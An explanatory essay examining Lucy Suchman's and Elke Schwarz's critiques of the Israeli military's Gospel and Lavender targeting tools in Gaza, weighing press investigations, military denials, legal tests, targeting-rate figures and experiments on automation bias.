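# Lucy Suchman and Elke Schwarz on AI targeting in Gaza and the claim of precision

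## How the Gospel and Lavender are reported to work, and what the Israeli military disputes

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender are two data tools that the Israeli military has used to help find targets in the Gaza Strip. The Gospel suggests buildings and other objects as targets. According to press accounts, Lavender scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, but the military calls it a database. The military says both tools make its intelligence work more precise. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of science and technology at Lancaster University, and Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, reject that claim. Suchman argued that the Gospel served to speed up destruction. Schwarz argued that Lavender speeds up killing and leads its users to defer to the machine.

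Suchman and Schwarz wrote separately, in response to different investigations. +972 Magazine published the first, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, on 30 November 2023, nearly eight weeks into the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October. The magazine produced it with Local Call, its Hebrew-language sister publication, from conversations with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. Suchman responded to it in *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine*, an essay she wrote in early 2024. Lavender was not yet public, so her argument concerns only the Gospel. The second investigation, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), appeared on 3 April 2024. It relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. Schwarz discussed its findings the same month in *Gaza war*, an article for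 The Conversation.

The public record is narrower than the amount of coverage suggests, because much of it comes through Yuval Abraham. He wrote both investigations and, with Rachel Szor, directed *NAZA*, a documentary about the same targeting systems that opened in Venice in September 2026. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film has 24 anonymous military and intelligence witnesses. The magazine's deputy editor, Reiff (2026), acknowledges in *‘NAZA’ is a blistering indictment of Israel’s deep moral rot* that regular readers will find much of it familiar, though he thinks it shows the systems in more detail than before. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. Fabian (2026), in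 a Hebrew commentary whose title translates as *The film NAZA's claims against the IDF are grave. So are its journalistic failures*, criticizes the film for dubious sources and missing context. Because the witnesses are anonymous, an outsider cannot tell how far the sources for the two investigations and the film overlap. Evidence that does not come through Abraham therefore deserves extra weight. It includes the military's own publications, a book and a lecture by two of its officers, and Human Rights Watch's work on all of these.

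Both tools are decision-support systems, meaning software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. They don't fire weapons themselves. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made quadcopter filled with explosives. According to The Signal's *Terminators* (2025), which features an interview with Suchman, a UN report found that those deployed in Libya in March 2020 could attack without a data link to their operator. Schwarz blurs this distinction when she takes the Lavender report as a sign that autonomous warfare has arrived, though a few sentences later she calls Lavender an "AI recommendation system", which is the better description.

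### The Gospel: a tool for objects

The facts about the Gospel are the least disputed, because the Israeli military has described the tool publicly. The military first used it in operations in 2021. According to the IDF (2024) in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the Gospel combines data from separate datasets and suggests that analysts look more closely at physical objects that are more likely to be linked to an armed group.

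+972's sources divided the targets that Israeli aircraft struck into four kinds. Tactical targets are standard military targets such as weapons stores and rocket launchers. Underground targets are mainly tunnels, some of which run beneath homes. "Power targets" are high-rises and public buildings, and the sources said the army attacks them so that a shocked population will put pressure on Hamas. The last kind is the family home of a suspected operative. The Gospel's automatic recommendations reportedly included such homes, and five sources said that each target file included an estimate of how many civilians a strike on a private residence might kill.

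It is hard to establish how much of this the software does by itself. Human Rights Watch (2024) found less information about the Gospel than about Lavender and could say only that the two probably share a learning method. Early on, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, judged in *Israel's Targeting AI* that even the Israeli military was unlikely to have an AI as sophisticated and autonomous as the reports implied.

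### Lavender: from surveillance data to a strike

A change in policy created the need for Lavender. In earlier wars, according to officers cited in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the army used the term "human target" only for senior operatives whom it was prepared to kill at home, with civilians around them. The list held a few dozen names. For each one, an officer cross-checked the evidence that the man was senior, found his address, and worked out when he would be home. After 7 October the army classed every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, and its staff could not build tens of thousands of cases by hand.

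The process starts with surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Yossi Sariel, who then headed Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, had outlined a very similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. He listed photographs, phone contacts and social media connections among the useful inputs.

The software then learns from data on known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives which characteristics, or features, they have in common. Sariel's examples of suspicious features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Human Rights Watch says the method is positive-unlabelled learning, citing a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200. Human Rights Watch believes the tool in the presentation is either Lavender or closely related to it.

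As its name indicates, the main limitation of positive-unlabelled learning is that it has confirmed examples of only one kind, here militants. An ordinary classifier would also train on confirmed non-militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, a group made up mostly of civilians but including some unidentified militants. The algorithm searches this group for people who resemble the confirmed militants, and a militant's brother or neighbour may resemble him closely in the data.

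The result is a rating from 1 to 100 for almost every person in Gaza. Officers then pick a threshold, and everyone who scores at or above it is listed as a target. The Unit 8200 officer described this step in his lecture: "We rank the results and determine the threshold." Lowering the threshold adds people who look less like a known militant than those already listed. If the scores are at all informative, a larger share of the people added will be wrongly identified as militants.

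Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 people score 90 or more and 8,000 of them are militants, while another 10,000 score from 80 to 89 and 5,000 of those are militants. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 doubles the list and cuts identification accuracy, the share of selected targets who are in fact militants, from 80 percent to 65 percent. An accuracy check at the old threshold doesn't cover the people added at the new one.

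A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". B. also said that the number of potential targets, which peaked at 37,000 people, depended on where officers set the threshold.

Widening the training labels changes the scores themselves. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. If the software learns to treat a rescue worker's phone habits as a sign of militancy, it will give higher scores to other people with similar civilian habits, and a strict threshold will protect them less. The loose definition can also hide the error. If the person who checks a sample of names also counts civil defence workers as Hamas, each one on the list will look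 like a correct identification.

The officers said the software also mistakenly flagged police, militants' relatives, residents who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned. One officer thought the category of "operative" was as much a problem as the software, and asked whether it includes a man who takes no salary from Hamas but helps it "with all sorts of things".

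About two weeks into the war, the army reportedly let officers adopt the lists wholesale, after intelligence staff had checked several hundred names by hand and put accuracy at 90 percent. From then on, the officers said, they approved junior suspects after confirming only that the target was male, which took one officer about 20 seconds. Marked people were then entered into location-tracking programs. One of these, Where's Daddy?, alerted a targeting officer when a person entered the family home. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

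Human Rights Watch established that the military uses a tool with this function, though it could not confirm any other technical details. It also warned that a phone is a poor proxy for a person in a war zone, where people change numbers and devices, and that neither cell-tower nor GPS data alone can locate a phone accurately enough for a precision attack. B., an insider, similarly said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had passed his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

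Once the software had placed a suspect at home, someone chose the munition. Officers could approve the strike only if the expected number of civilian deaths did not exceed a limit, the civilian-casualty allowance. Three sources said that the military used only unguided bombs against junior operatives because guided ones were expensive. The military answered in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) that the clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided, and that its aircraft compute a release point for the unguided ones to keep them accurate.

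That exchange is about weapon precision, or how reliably a munition hits its aim point, which has no bearing on whether the list correctly identified militants. A guided bomb can hit the correct window and kill a man who was never a militant, while an unguided bomb can kill an actual militant by collapsing the house on him and his family. Officials and critics who call the campaign precise or imprecise may mean either the weapons or the list.

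### The two legal tests

Two rules of the law of war apply to different parts of this sequence. One is distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at military objectives and not at civilians, which governs who and what goes on the list. The IDF states separate tests for objects and people. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. A person qualifies by belonging to an organised armed group or by taking a direct part in hostilities. The Gospel's suggestions therefore have to pass the test for objects, and Lavender's names have to pass the test for people.

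Junior rank does not protect a Hamas soldier from attack under the second test, and one of +972's more critical sources, an officer called A., accepted that killing any Hamas soldier is "clearly permitted". A civil defence worker with no military role is a civilian, so the training labels matter legally as well as technically. Human Rights Watch objects more broadly that the law presumes a person is a civilian, while giving the whole population suspicion scores pushes towards the opposite presumption.

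Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and it applies to each strike individually. Even if a target list contained only militants and so satisfied distinction, each strike would still have to be assessed for proportionality, since the militant may be at home with ten other people.

In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds Lavender in breach of international humanitarian law. Such a finding is only as reliable as the account of how officers used the tool, and the military disputes that account.

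### The military's version

The military's fullest statement is the page it published on 18 June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026, some weeks after *NAZA* opened. According to the page, which now ends with a set of questions and answers, a trained analyst identifies the target. The analyst may start from a Gospel suggestion but has to examine the sources behind it, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander, who is not one of the intelligence officers, then decides whether to strike, and each strike requires its own assessment of military advantage and civilian harm. The page describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises existing intelligence about operatives. It says neither tool may be the sole basis for a target, "regardless of how accurate they are".

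Parts of the military's account directly contradict the press reports. In its April 2024 statement to The Guardian, the military denied using any AI system that identifies operatives or tries to predict whether someone is an operative. It also denied that Lavender is a list of people cleared for attack, that the military assesses expected civilian deaths by category instead of for each strike, and that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It insisted to +972 that an analyst must examine every target independently. The six officers described a period in which there was almost no such examination and a fixed allowance for civilian deaths applied to all junior suspects.

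The denial about prediction is the weakest of these. In the February 2023 presentation, the Unit 8200 officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that rates people by how likely they are to be associated with a militant group. The tool was already in use in Gaza in 2021. It may not be what the military calls Lavender, but the denial covers any such system, so the two statements conflict unless the military had retired the tool by April 2024.

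The military's language about the Gospel has also shifted. On 2 November 2023 its spokesperson said that the system "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". That December, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military as saying that it was using AI to select many targets in real time. By June 2024 the military was saying that the tools could not "select or generate targets on their own". A generous reader can reconcile these statements by reading "produce" as "suggest".

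Elsewhere the two accounts conflict less than the tone of the argument implies. On its page, the military disputes the claim that AI autonomously selects strike targets. The Lavender report, whatever its headline suggested, described people who approved the targets but contributed almost nothing by doing so. A database that is "not a list of confirmed military operatives" could still supply a ranked list of suspected ones. The officers also agreed with the military that Hamas places fighters and tunnels among civilians. Most importantly, both accounts can be true because the page sets out what the procedures require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war.

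Outsiders cannot check the most important facts: which threshold applied on which date, who counted as an operative in the training data, and how many strikes began with either tool. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. RUSI's writer on the subject changed his view somewhat over the first nine months of the war. He had described the Gospel's role in targeting as limited, and then found that the reporting on Lavender challenged many assumptions. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, he judged that the evidence pointed more to speed than to accuracy, and that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

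## Lucy Suchman's argument that AI targeting served speed, not precision

Suchman reached a similar view about speed in January 2024, months before RUSI's assessment. She also concluded that the military's talk of AI-enabled precision was a "pretext" for unrestrained killing.

### From a bombing policy to a "pretext"

Suchman traces the military's need for AI targeting to its bombing policy. After 7 October, according to the press account, the military bombed a wider range of buildings and accepted more civilian deaths. It also treated the tunnels under Gaza as legitimate targets, which in her view made the whole territory "fair game". A policy like this uses up targets quickly, and she argues that the military designed the Gospel to provide a constant supply of new ones.

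The military had the tool by 2021, so it can't have built it for the policy of October 2023. But the military was short of targets before the war. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks of bombing in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2019 the army set up a targets directorate to produce targets faster with AI.

Advocates of data-driven targeting had defended it as a way to obey the law of war, arguing that better information would let an army hit the right targets. In Gaza, Suchman says, the justification became the rate of destruction. Her main evidence is a remark by the military's spokesman, Rear Admiral Daniel Hagari.

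She also objects to treating data as plain fact. In her account, a phone's location is the product of a long chain in which equipment picks up a signal, software sorts it into a category that somebody devised, and someone infers what the category means. By the time an analyst sees the location, it may look like a simple observation. She argues that armies want to rely on the data because they have already invested in surveillance, and she does not accept that they collect so much of it because it has proved useful.

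Outsiders, she adds, don't know how the military checks its data or what assumptions lie behind labels such as "persons of interest". This leaves open whether the data are wrong, but OPB had already reported one specific flaw. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, studied an early trial of the Gospel in 2021. It found that the system had plenty of examples of targets but lacked examples of things analysts had examined and rejected, because the military had not kept them. The software therefore had little chance to learn from its users' corrections. Blaise Misztal, the institute's vice president for policy, said in 2023 that he hoped the military had since fixed this.

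Suchman's last premise is that Israel wants to be a leading seller of military technology, and that buyers prefer systems an army has used in battle. She names Palantir and Eric Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, among the companies seeking a share of the arms boom. Such a market gives people a reason to exaggerate what their tools can do, but it doesn't show that they did. Suchman also offers no evidence that anyone has tried to sell the Gospel.

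Much of Suchman's argument comes from her earlier research on the United States. Her 2020 paper *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* disputed American claims of precision in counterterrorism strikes and criticised Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse surveillance imagery. According to *Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Counterterrorism...*, a summary of the paper in Peace Science Digest, she argued that automation compounds existing problems with the criteria for deciding who is a threat. Suppose that software is right 95 percent of the time when it identifies men who match a behavioural profile. If the profile is a poor guide to who is a militant, the software will still select many civilians, and running it faster will select more.

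*Imaginaries of omniscience* (Suchman, 2023) then traced the Pentagon's hope of complete, real-time "situational awareness" to Cold War ideas about computerised command. These papers give her good reason to distrust any military that claims to see everything, but they aren't evidence about Gaza. Her case there depends on the figures and on what Israeli officers said.

### How much faster

The best-known figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff. He told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 its new "machine" produced 100 in a day. Taken literally, that is a 730-fold increase in the daily rate.

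The baseline of 50 targets a year can't cover everything the army attacked. It struck more than 5,000 targets in the 2014 war, which would have taken a century to prepare at that rate. Kochavi may have meant a narrower class of target, or an unusually slow period. His "machine" was also more than one program, since the directorate he described employs hundreds of officers and soldiers. Of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in 2021, only about 200 came from the Gospel.

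Tal Mimran, a law lecturer at the Hebrew University who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, gave NPR a more cautious comparison. He said a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and its associated systems could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days. By his figures, the software is at least 50 times as fast. Kochavi and Mimran give very different figures, but both describe a very large increase, and neither is a critic of the system.

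The record of targets struck is less simple than the record of targets produced. The totals below are +972 Magazine's figures for five campaigns in Gaza, and the daily averages are calculated from them.

| Campaign | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
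| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

In 2021, when the army first used the Gospel in a war, it struck fewer targets a day than it had in 2008 or 2012, so the tool's arrival did not by itself speed up the bombing. In 2023 the daily rate was about three times that of 2021, and the military kept it up for five weeks without running out of targets. A senior officer had told the Jerusalem Post earlier that year that the army could, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them. This fits Suchman's claim that the tool removed a limit on the bombing.

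A looser definition of a target would also have removed that limit. Once the army counted the home of every junior Hamas member as a target, it had thousands more to strike, whatever software it used. The totals don't show how much of the increase came from each change, and the military has not said how many of the 15,000 targets the Gospel first suggested.

The figures for power targets point more clearly to policy. The military said that 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets it bombed, almost half, were power targets. It had struck only nine in the whole of the 2021 war. Finding a tower block doesn't require machine learning, and linking one to Hamas was apparently not hard either. A former intelligence official said that "there is no building that does not have something of Hamas in it". These numbers are good evidence for Suchman's first premise, that commanders had chosen a far more destructive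 campaign, but much weaker evidence that the Gospel drove it.

Power targets also show how a change in policy can make a careful target file wrong. One source said that staff compiled these files on the assumption that the building would be empty, so they put expected civilian deaths at zero. Emptying a tower took two to three hours of phone calls and warning shots, with people's departure monitored by drone. In October 2023 the air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, said it no longer fired warning shots at roofs "where there is an enemy". Residents said that Israel bombed the 12-storey Al-Taj building without warning on 25 October and that about 120 people were buried under it. The magazine assumed that Al-Taj was a power target but could not confirm it. If it was, and if its file dated from before the war, the estimate of zero no longer applied when Israel bombed the building, however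 good the intelligence about it was.

### What Hagari said

Suchman quotes Hagari as acknowledging that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". She says this admission must disturb anyone who has defended data-driven targeting on moral grounds. The +972 report includes the quote and dates it to 9 October 2023.

In a clarification on 25 December, the IDF (2023) denied that Hagari had said it, in Hebrew or in English. By the military's account, he was briefing Israeli military correspondents on 10 October about the choice of targets and munitions, and he spoke of balancing accuracy against the scope of damage and said that the army was "focusing on maximum damage". A November note by an X user, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2023), has a similar but fuller version, in which Hagari says that between the two, "right now we are busy with what produces maximum damage".

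Most translators rendered the Hebrew word at issue, *diyuk*, as "accuracy". The military prefers "exactness" and says Hagari meant exactness in choosing which parts of Hamas to hit. In earlier wars Israel wanted to weaken Hamas and picked its targets selectively, whereas now it wanted to destroy the group's military capability altogether. But the military quotes fragments of Hagari's remark, and it added in brackets the words that limit the remark to the selection of Hamas targets.

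So the sentence Suchman uses is probably a paraphrase that came to be repeated as a quotation. In every version, Hagari puts damage first for the time being. In the popular one he also dismisses accuracy, which readers can easily take to mean that the army didn't care whether it hit Hamas or civilians. He doesn't mention the Gospel in any of them. Suchman wrote her essay after the clarification appeared and should have addressed it.

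She could have made the point without the disputed sentence. In its clarification, the military says that it moved from choosing exact targets "to striking as many Hamas military targets as possible". It thereby concedes a shift in emphasis towards quantity, but not that the targets were wrong. On the evening of the disputed briefing, Hagari (2023) said in *Press Briefing by IDF Spokesperson Rear Admiral Daniel Hagari, October 10th, Evening* that the air force was striking every neighbourhood where it had "even a chip of intelligence" about terrorist activity. Tishler told reporters that month that the air force had attacked entire neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner", but insisted that every strike had a legitimate military target. By 27 December, in *Statement by the IAF Chief of Staff, Brigadier General Omer Tischler* (the military's spelling of his name), Tischler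 (2023) was describing the whole campaign since 7 October as "precise, focused, and process-based".

The closest match to the misquoted line is in the +972 report, where a former intelligence officer says of the Gospel itself that the "emphasis is on quantity and not on quality".

Even with better quotations, Suchman is wrong that the argument for AI targeting had shifted from precision to speed, because the military was making both arguments at once. In its statement of 2 November 2023, it praised the Gospel for producing targets quickly and quoted a senior intelligence official who called the resulting strikes precise, "causing great damage to the enemy and minimal damage to non-combatants".

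In practice, speed and care compete for the same analysts' time, although software that reads more intelligence than any analyst can might in principle find more targets and also make fewer mistakes. A member of the targets directorate said that his unit worked like a factory, with "no time to delve deep into the target", and that its superiors judged it by how many targets it produced. Suchman told NPR that this acceleration leaves reviewers less and less room for judgement, a problem that Elke Schwarz later made central to her argument about deference to machines.

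### Whether the destruction proves bad faith

In the same NPR interview, in December 2023, Suchman said the attack appeared to be aimed at "maximum devastation". If the AI was working as the military claimed, she asked, "how do you explain that?"

The sociologist Ori Schwarz later took up this question. One possible answer is that the tool worked and commanders used it to carry out a very destructive policy. +972's sources, though critical, lean toward this view. They said the army knew roughly how many civilians each strike on a home would kill, and one said, "Nothing happens by accident." If they are right, the death toll shows how many deaths commanders were prepared to accept, but little about how good the intelligence was.

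Calling precision a "pretext" is also a claim about motive, that officials gave precision as their reason while acting on another. The amount of rubble can't establish this, because there could be just as much if officials had sincerely believed in a bad tool. There is some testimony about motive, but it concerns power targets. A source who had helped find high-rises in earlier offensives said he understood the Hamas floor to be "an excuse" for causing a lot of destruction. He was describing a pretext about a building's military value, not about the precision of AI.

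Suchman later dropped the word. In the version that the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S) posted in July 2024, she calls AI-enabled precision a "confabulation", which in psychology means a false account that the speaker believes. The new term is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on bad faith. She also corrected her casualty figure from more than 25,000 civilian casualties to nearly 30,000 Palestinian casualties, which is safer because Gaza's health ministry doesn't say how many of the dead were fighters. Both versions say that about 70 percent of Gaza's buildings and critical infrastructure had been destroyed. In mid-December, an independent analysis had found that one in three buildings was damaged or destroyed.

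Noah Sylvia, the analyst who wrote RUSI's assessment, agrees with Suchman about speed but argues in RUSI's commentary that such tools could make targeting more careful. Software could combine several kinds of intelligence about a suspect and show an analyst how certain the match is. It could also show a planner how many civilians each choice of bomb and location would probably kill, in time to change the plan or cancel the strike.

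He found little sign that Israel was using its tools like this. Given the number of strikes, he doubted that people were thoroughly examining every target or that legal advisers could have scrutinised each one. He also distinguishes precision from discrimination, or hitting only the intended target. A guided 900-kilogram bomb is precise, but its lethal radius is hundreds of metres.

Sylvia's most useful test is whether the military learned from its errors. After a strike, analysts can compare the expected deaths with the actual ones and feed the result back into the software. Without that step, the software repeats its mistakes and may get worse as conditions change. Sylvia saw no indication that the military was doing this, although he thought deaths were fairly easy to verify from reports in Gaza and Israel's own surveillance. A secretive army might not publish such reviews, so their absence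 from the public record is only weak evidence that there were none. If there were none, the military had no good basis for saying that the tools reduced civilian harm.

Sylvia blames any failure of accuracy or discrimination "solely on human choices". Suchman would hardly deny that people are responsible, but she places some of those choices inside the software, in the categories its designers gave it. In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, she asks governments to move money from algorithmic warfare to de-escalation, negotiated settlements and eventual demilitarisation, rather than improve the software.

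Her case for that rests on a view of war as ungovernable, which the record of one tool in Gaza can't prove. Her point about categories is harder for Sylvia to answer. A military could correct many false matches by giving its analysts time and checking the results of its strikes. But if it counted civil defence workers as Hamas, it would record their deaths as successes even after checking.

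## Elke Schwarz's argument that people defer to the machine

Schwarz worries more about the person who has to check the software's results than about the categories inside it. In her April 2024 article, she argues that the human decision to attack had become almost meaningless with Lavender, and that fast targeting systems tend to have this effect on their users' decisions. She doesn't claim that Lavender attacked anyone without a human decision.

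### From a fast tool to a thin decision

Schwarz's article contains a chain of causes that starts with speed, although she doesn't set it out as a chain. Militaries divide an attack into a "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Lavender and Where's Daddy? automate the early steps, from finding a person to tracking him and marking him for attack. People think more slowly than these systems work, so human review slows the whole process, and an army that wants more targets has a reason to reduce the reviewer's role.

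Schwarz says that people tend to trust computers, "especially when they move too fast for us to follow". Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system even when other information contradicts it. A fast process also feels urgent, which she thinks favours action over inaction. People also feel less responsible for a result that a computer produced. Terms such as "collateral damage" and "military necessity" then stop restraining anyone and become "channels for producing more violence". For example, an officer who knows that a strike is allowed to kill up to a certain number of civilians may stop asking whether it needs to kill any.

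These links don't always hold. A rushed reviewer may distrust the software, and one who trusts it may still feel responsible for every death. On responsibility, Al Jazeera's *Can AI systems make moral decisions in war?*, a July 2026 article that quotes Schwarz at length, cites research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The research found that people who hand a task to an AI become more willing to do things they would otherwise avoid. But the Lavender officers were approving recommendations, which is not quite the same as handing over the task.

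Schwarz says that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, and that outsiders can hardly verify whether the military used such systems, how extensively, or how they work. She reasonably finds the reported functions "entirely plausible", but plausibility can't show what officers did. She also seems mistaken in suggesting that a key equation in Lavender was "male equals militant". In +972 Magazine's account, officers checked whether targets were male after the software had produced its list, and a list of 37,000 names can't have included every man in Gaza. If anything, the correction helps her argument, because it places the crude rule in the human review.

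The moral theory behind the article predates Lavender. Defenders of autonomous weapons say that machines would kill more precisely and without fear or anger. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) drew on the history of systematic killing to dispute that this would be an improvement. According to Utrecht University's summary, they argue that such weapons turn human targets into objects without rights, and that an army may also wrongly identify these people as combatants. They wrote about weapons that attack on their own, so their argument applies to Lavender only by analogy.

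Schwarz has since drawn the analogy herself. In *Elke Schwartz* (the magazine's spelling), an interview with Whittaker for TANK, she said that decision-support systems place people in an "accelerated technological action chain" that erodes moral restraint. She granted that ordinary bombs and missiles still do most of the damage, and that technology can help an army follow the law, for instance by estimating collateral damage, but she objected that AI has brought "a greater tolerance for violence".

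Some testimony from Israel supports this. In a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald carried, people familiar with the Israeli military's practices said it had significantly expanded the number of civilian casualties it would accept, and some argued that automation enabled the change. But commanders might have raised the limits after 7 October whatever tools they had, so the timing doesn't show whether automation led to the higher limits or the decision to raise them came first.

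People also misjudge targets without software, which is a harder problem for Schwarz. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller had challenged the idea of "the human" on which critics of autonomous weapons rely, and Schwarz and Renic (2025) replied in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. Her more recent remarks to Al Jazeera don't assume that soldiers judge well. She said that ethical and legal deliberation "takes time" and that militaries are giving it up for "speed and scale". Time pressure would limit deliberation even for a reviewer who distrusts every recommendation.

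### Why an officer might take 20 seconds

One officer told +972 Magazine, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," and added, "I had zero added value as a human." Fortune (2024) could not verify the sources' accounts, which conflict with the military's stated procedure. RUSI said such hurried reviews probably resulted from a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue.

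That list omits permission to make only a token check. A reviewer with automation bias would accept the software's answer even if he had the time and a duty to check it. A reviewer under time pressure would check it if his superiors gave him time. A reviewer whose orders allow a token check may be doing exactly what the army asked of him, whatever he thinks of the software.

The testimony is clearest about orders, because the officers said the army let them rely on a token check. There is also good testimony about pressure. A source quoted by Schwarz said of the demand for more targets, "They really shouted at us." Automation bias among individual reviewers has the least support. The officer who said he had "zero added value" seems to have known that his approval was a formality. Commanders may have put too much trust in the sample check that found 90 percent accuracy, but that was a policy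 decision, which Schwarz's account of the overwhelmed operator's psychology doesn't explain.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) draw the same distinction in *What is Human in Judgment?*. If procedures call for staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, they write, the cause lies in decisions made high in the organisation. They also doubt the testimony, citing the Washington Post to say that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. But commanders can accept both a low confidence level and a short review.

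At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the list would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 days for a hundred officers working eight-hour shifts. This is a heavy load in wartime, but the army's targets directorate had hundreds of staff, so the software's speed did not force anyone to review a name in 20 seconds. If officers did so, someone had decided that a name wasn't worth more time, or that the bombing couldn't wait.

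More time would not have helped much if officers still checked only that the target was male. That check can catch a phone that has passed from a suspect to his wife, but not one that has passed to a son or a brother, which is the common mistake B. described.

Schwarz's other example is the Pentagon's Project Maven, which by 2024 had grown from analysing sensor data into recommending targets. Schwarz cites the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, who reported that an operator could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, against 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. A US army officer who was learning the system described agreeing with it as "Accept. Accept, Accept".

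The example proves less than Schwarz wants it to. Operators without Maven already spent only two minutes on a target, and the figures don't include how often anyone rejected a recommendation or got one wrong. The hourly totals would also be the same whether the software mostly saved operators from copying coordinates between screens or cut into the time they spent judging the evidence.

### What the experiments found

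Accidents have happened both when people trusted a machine too much and when they trusted it too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents involving the Patriot missile system that killed three people in 2003. An automated aid made an error, and the organisation habitually left the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after rejecting a correct reading from their combat system, according to Kahn and colleagues.

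*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest rates of deference. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 650 milliseconds apiece, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

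In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8 percent of the time. In an online version with 423 people, participants reversed their answer in 67.3 percent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. A plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box swayed people almost as often as a humanoid one.

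These numbers are striking, but the participants were unsure of what they had seen and couldn't look again, so it made some sense to listen to a second observer. There was also no human adviser for comparison. People were less willing to reclassify civilians as enemies than enemies as civilians, which conflicts with Schwarz's view that such systems favour action. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that researchers should repeat the work with trained personnel.

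Horowitz and Kahn tested both human and AI advisers. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds, then gave them advice from an AI or a human analyst that was randomly correct or incorrect. Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. They switched most often for a human analyst with extensive training, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. The estimated chance of switching on an AI's advice was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those who knew most.

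In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds where an AI contradicted their first answer, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Among only those rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right. That may reflect confidence in what they saw as much as distrust of the machine.

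Cadets were easier to sway on a moral question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 41 US cadets work with a robot assistant for three months and 21 with a human one. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. When the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, they deferred to the robot about as often as to the human, with 48.8 percent and 47.6 percent changing their answers. Of the 30 who changed, 28 did so again when the assistant gave the opposite advice.

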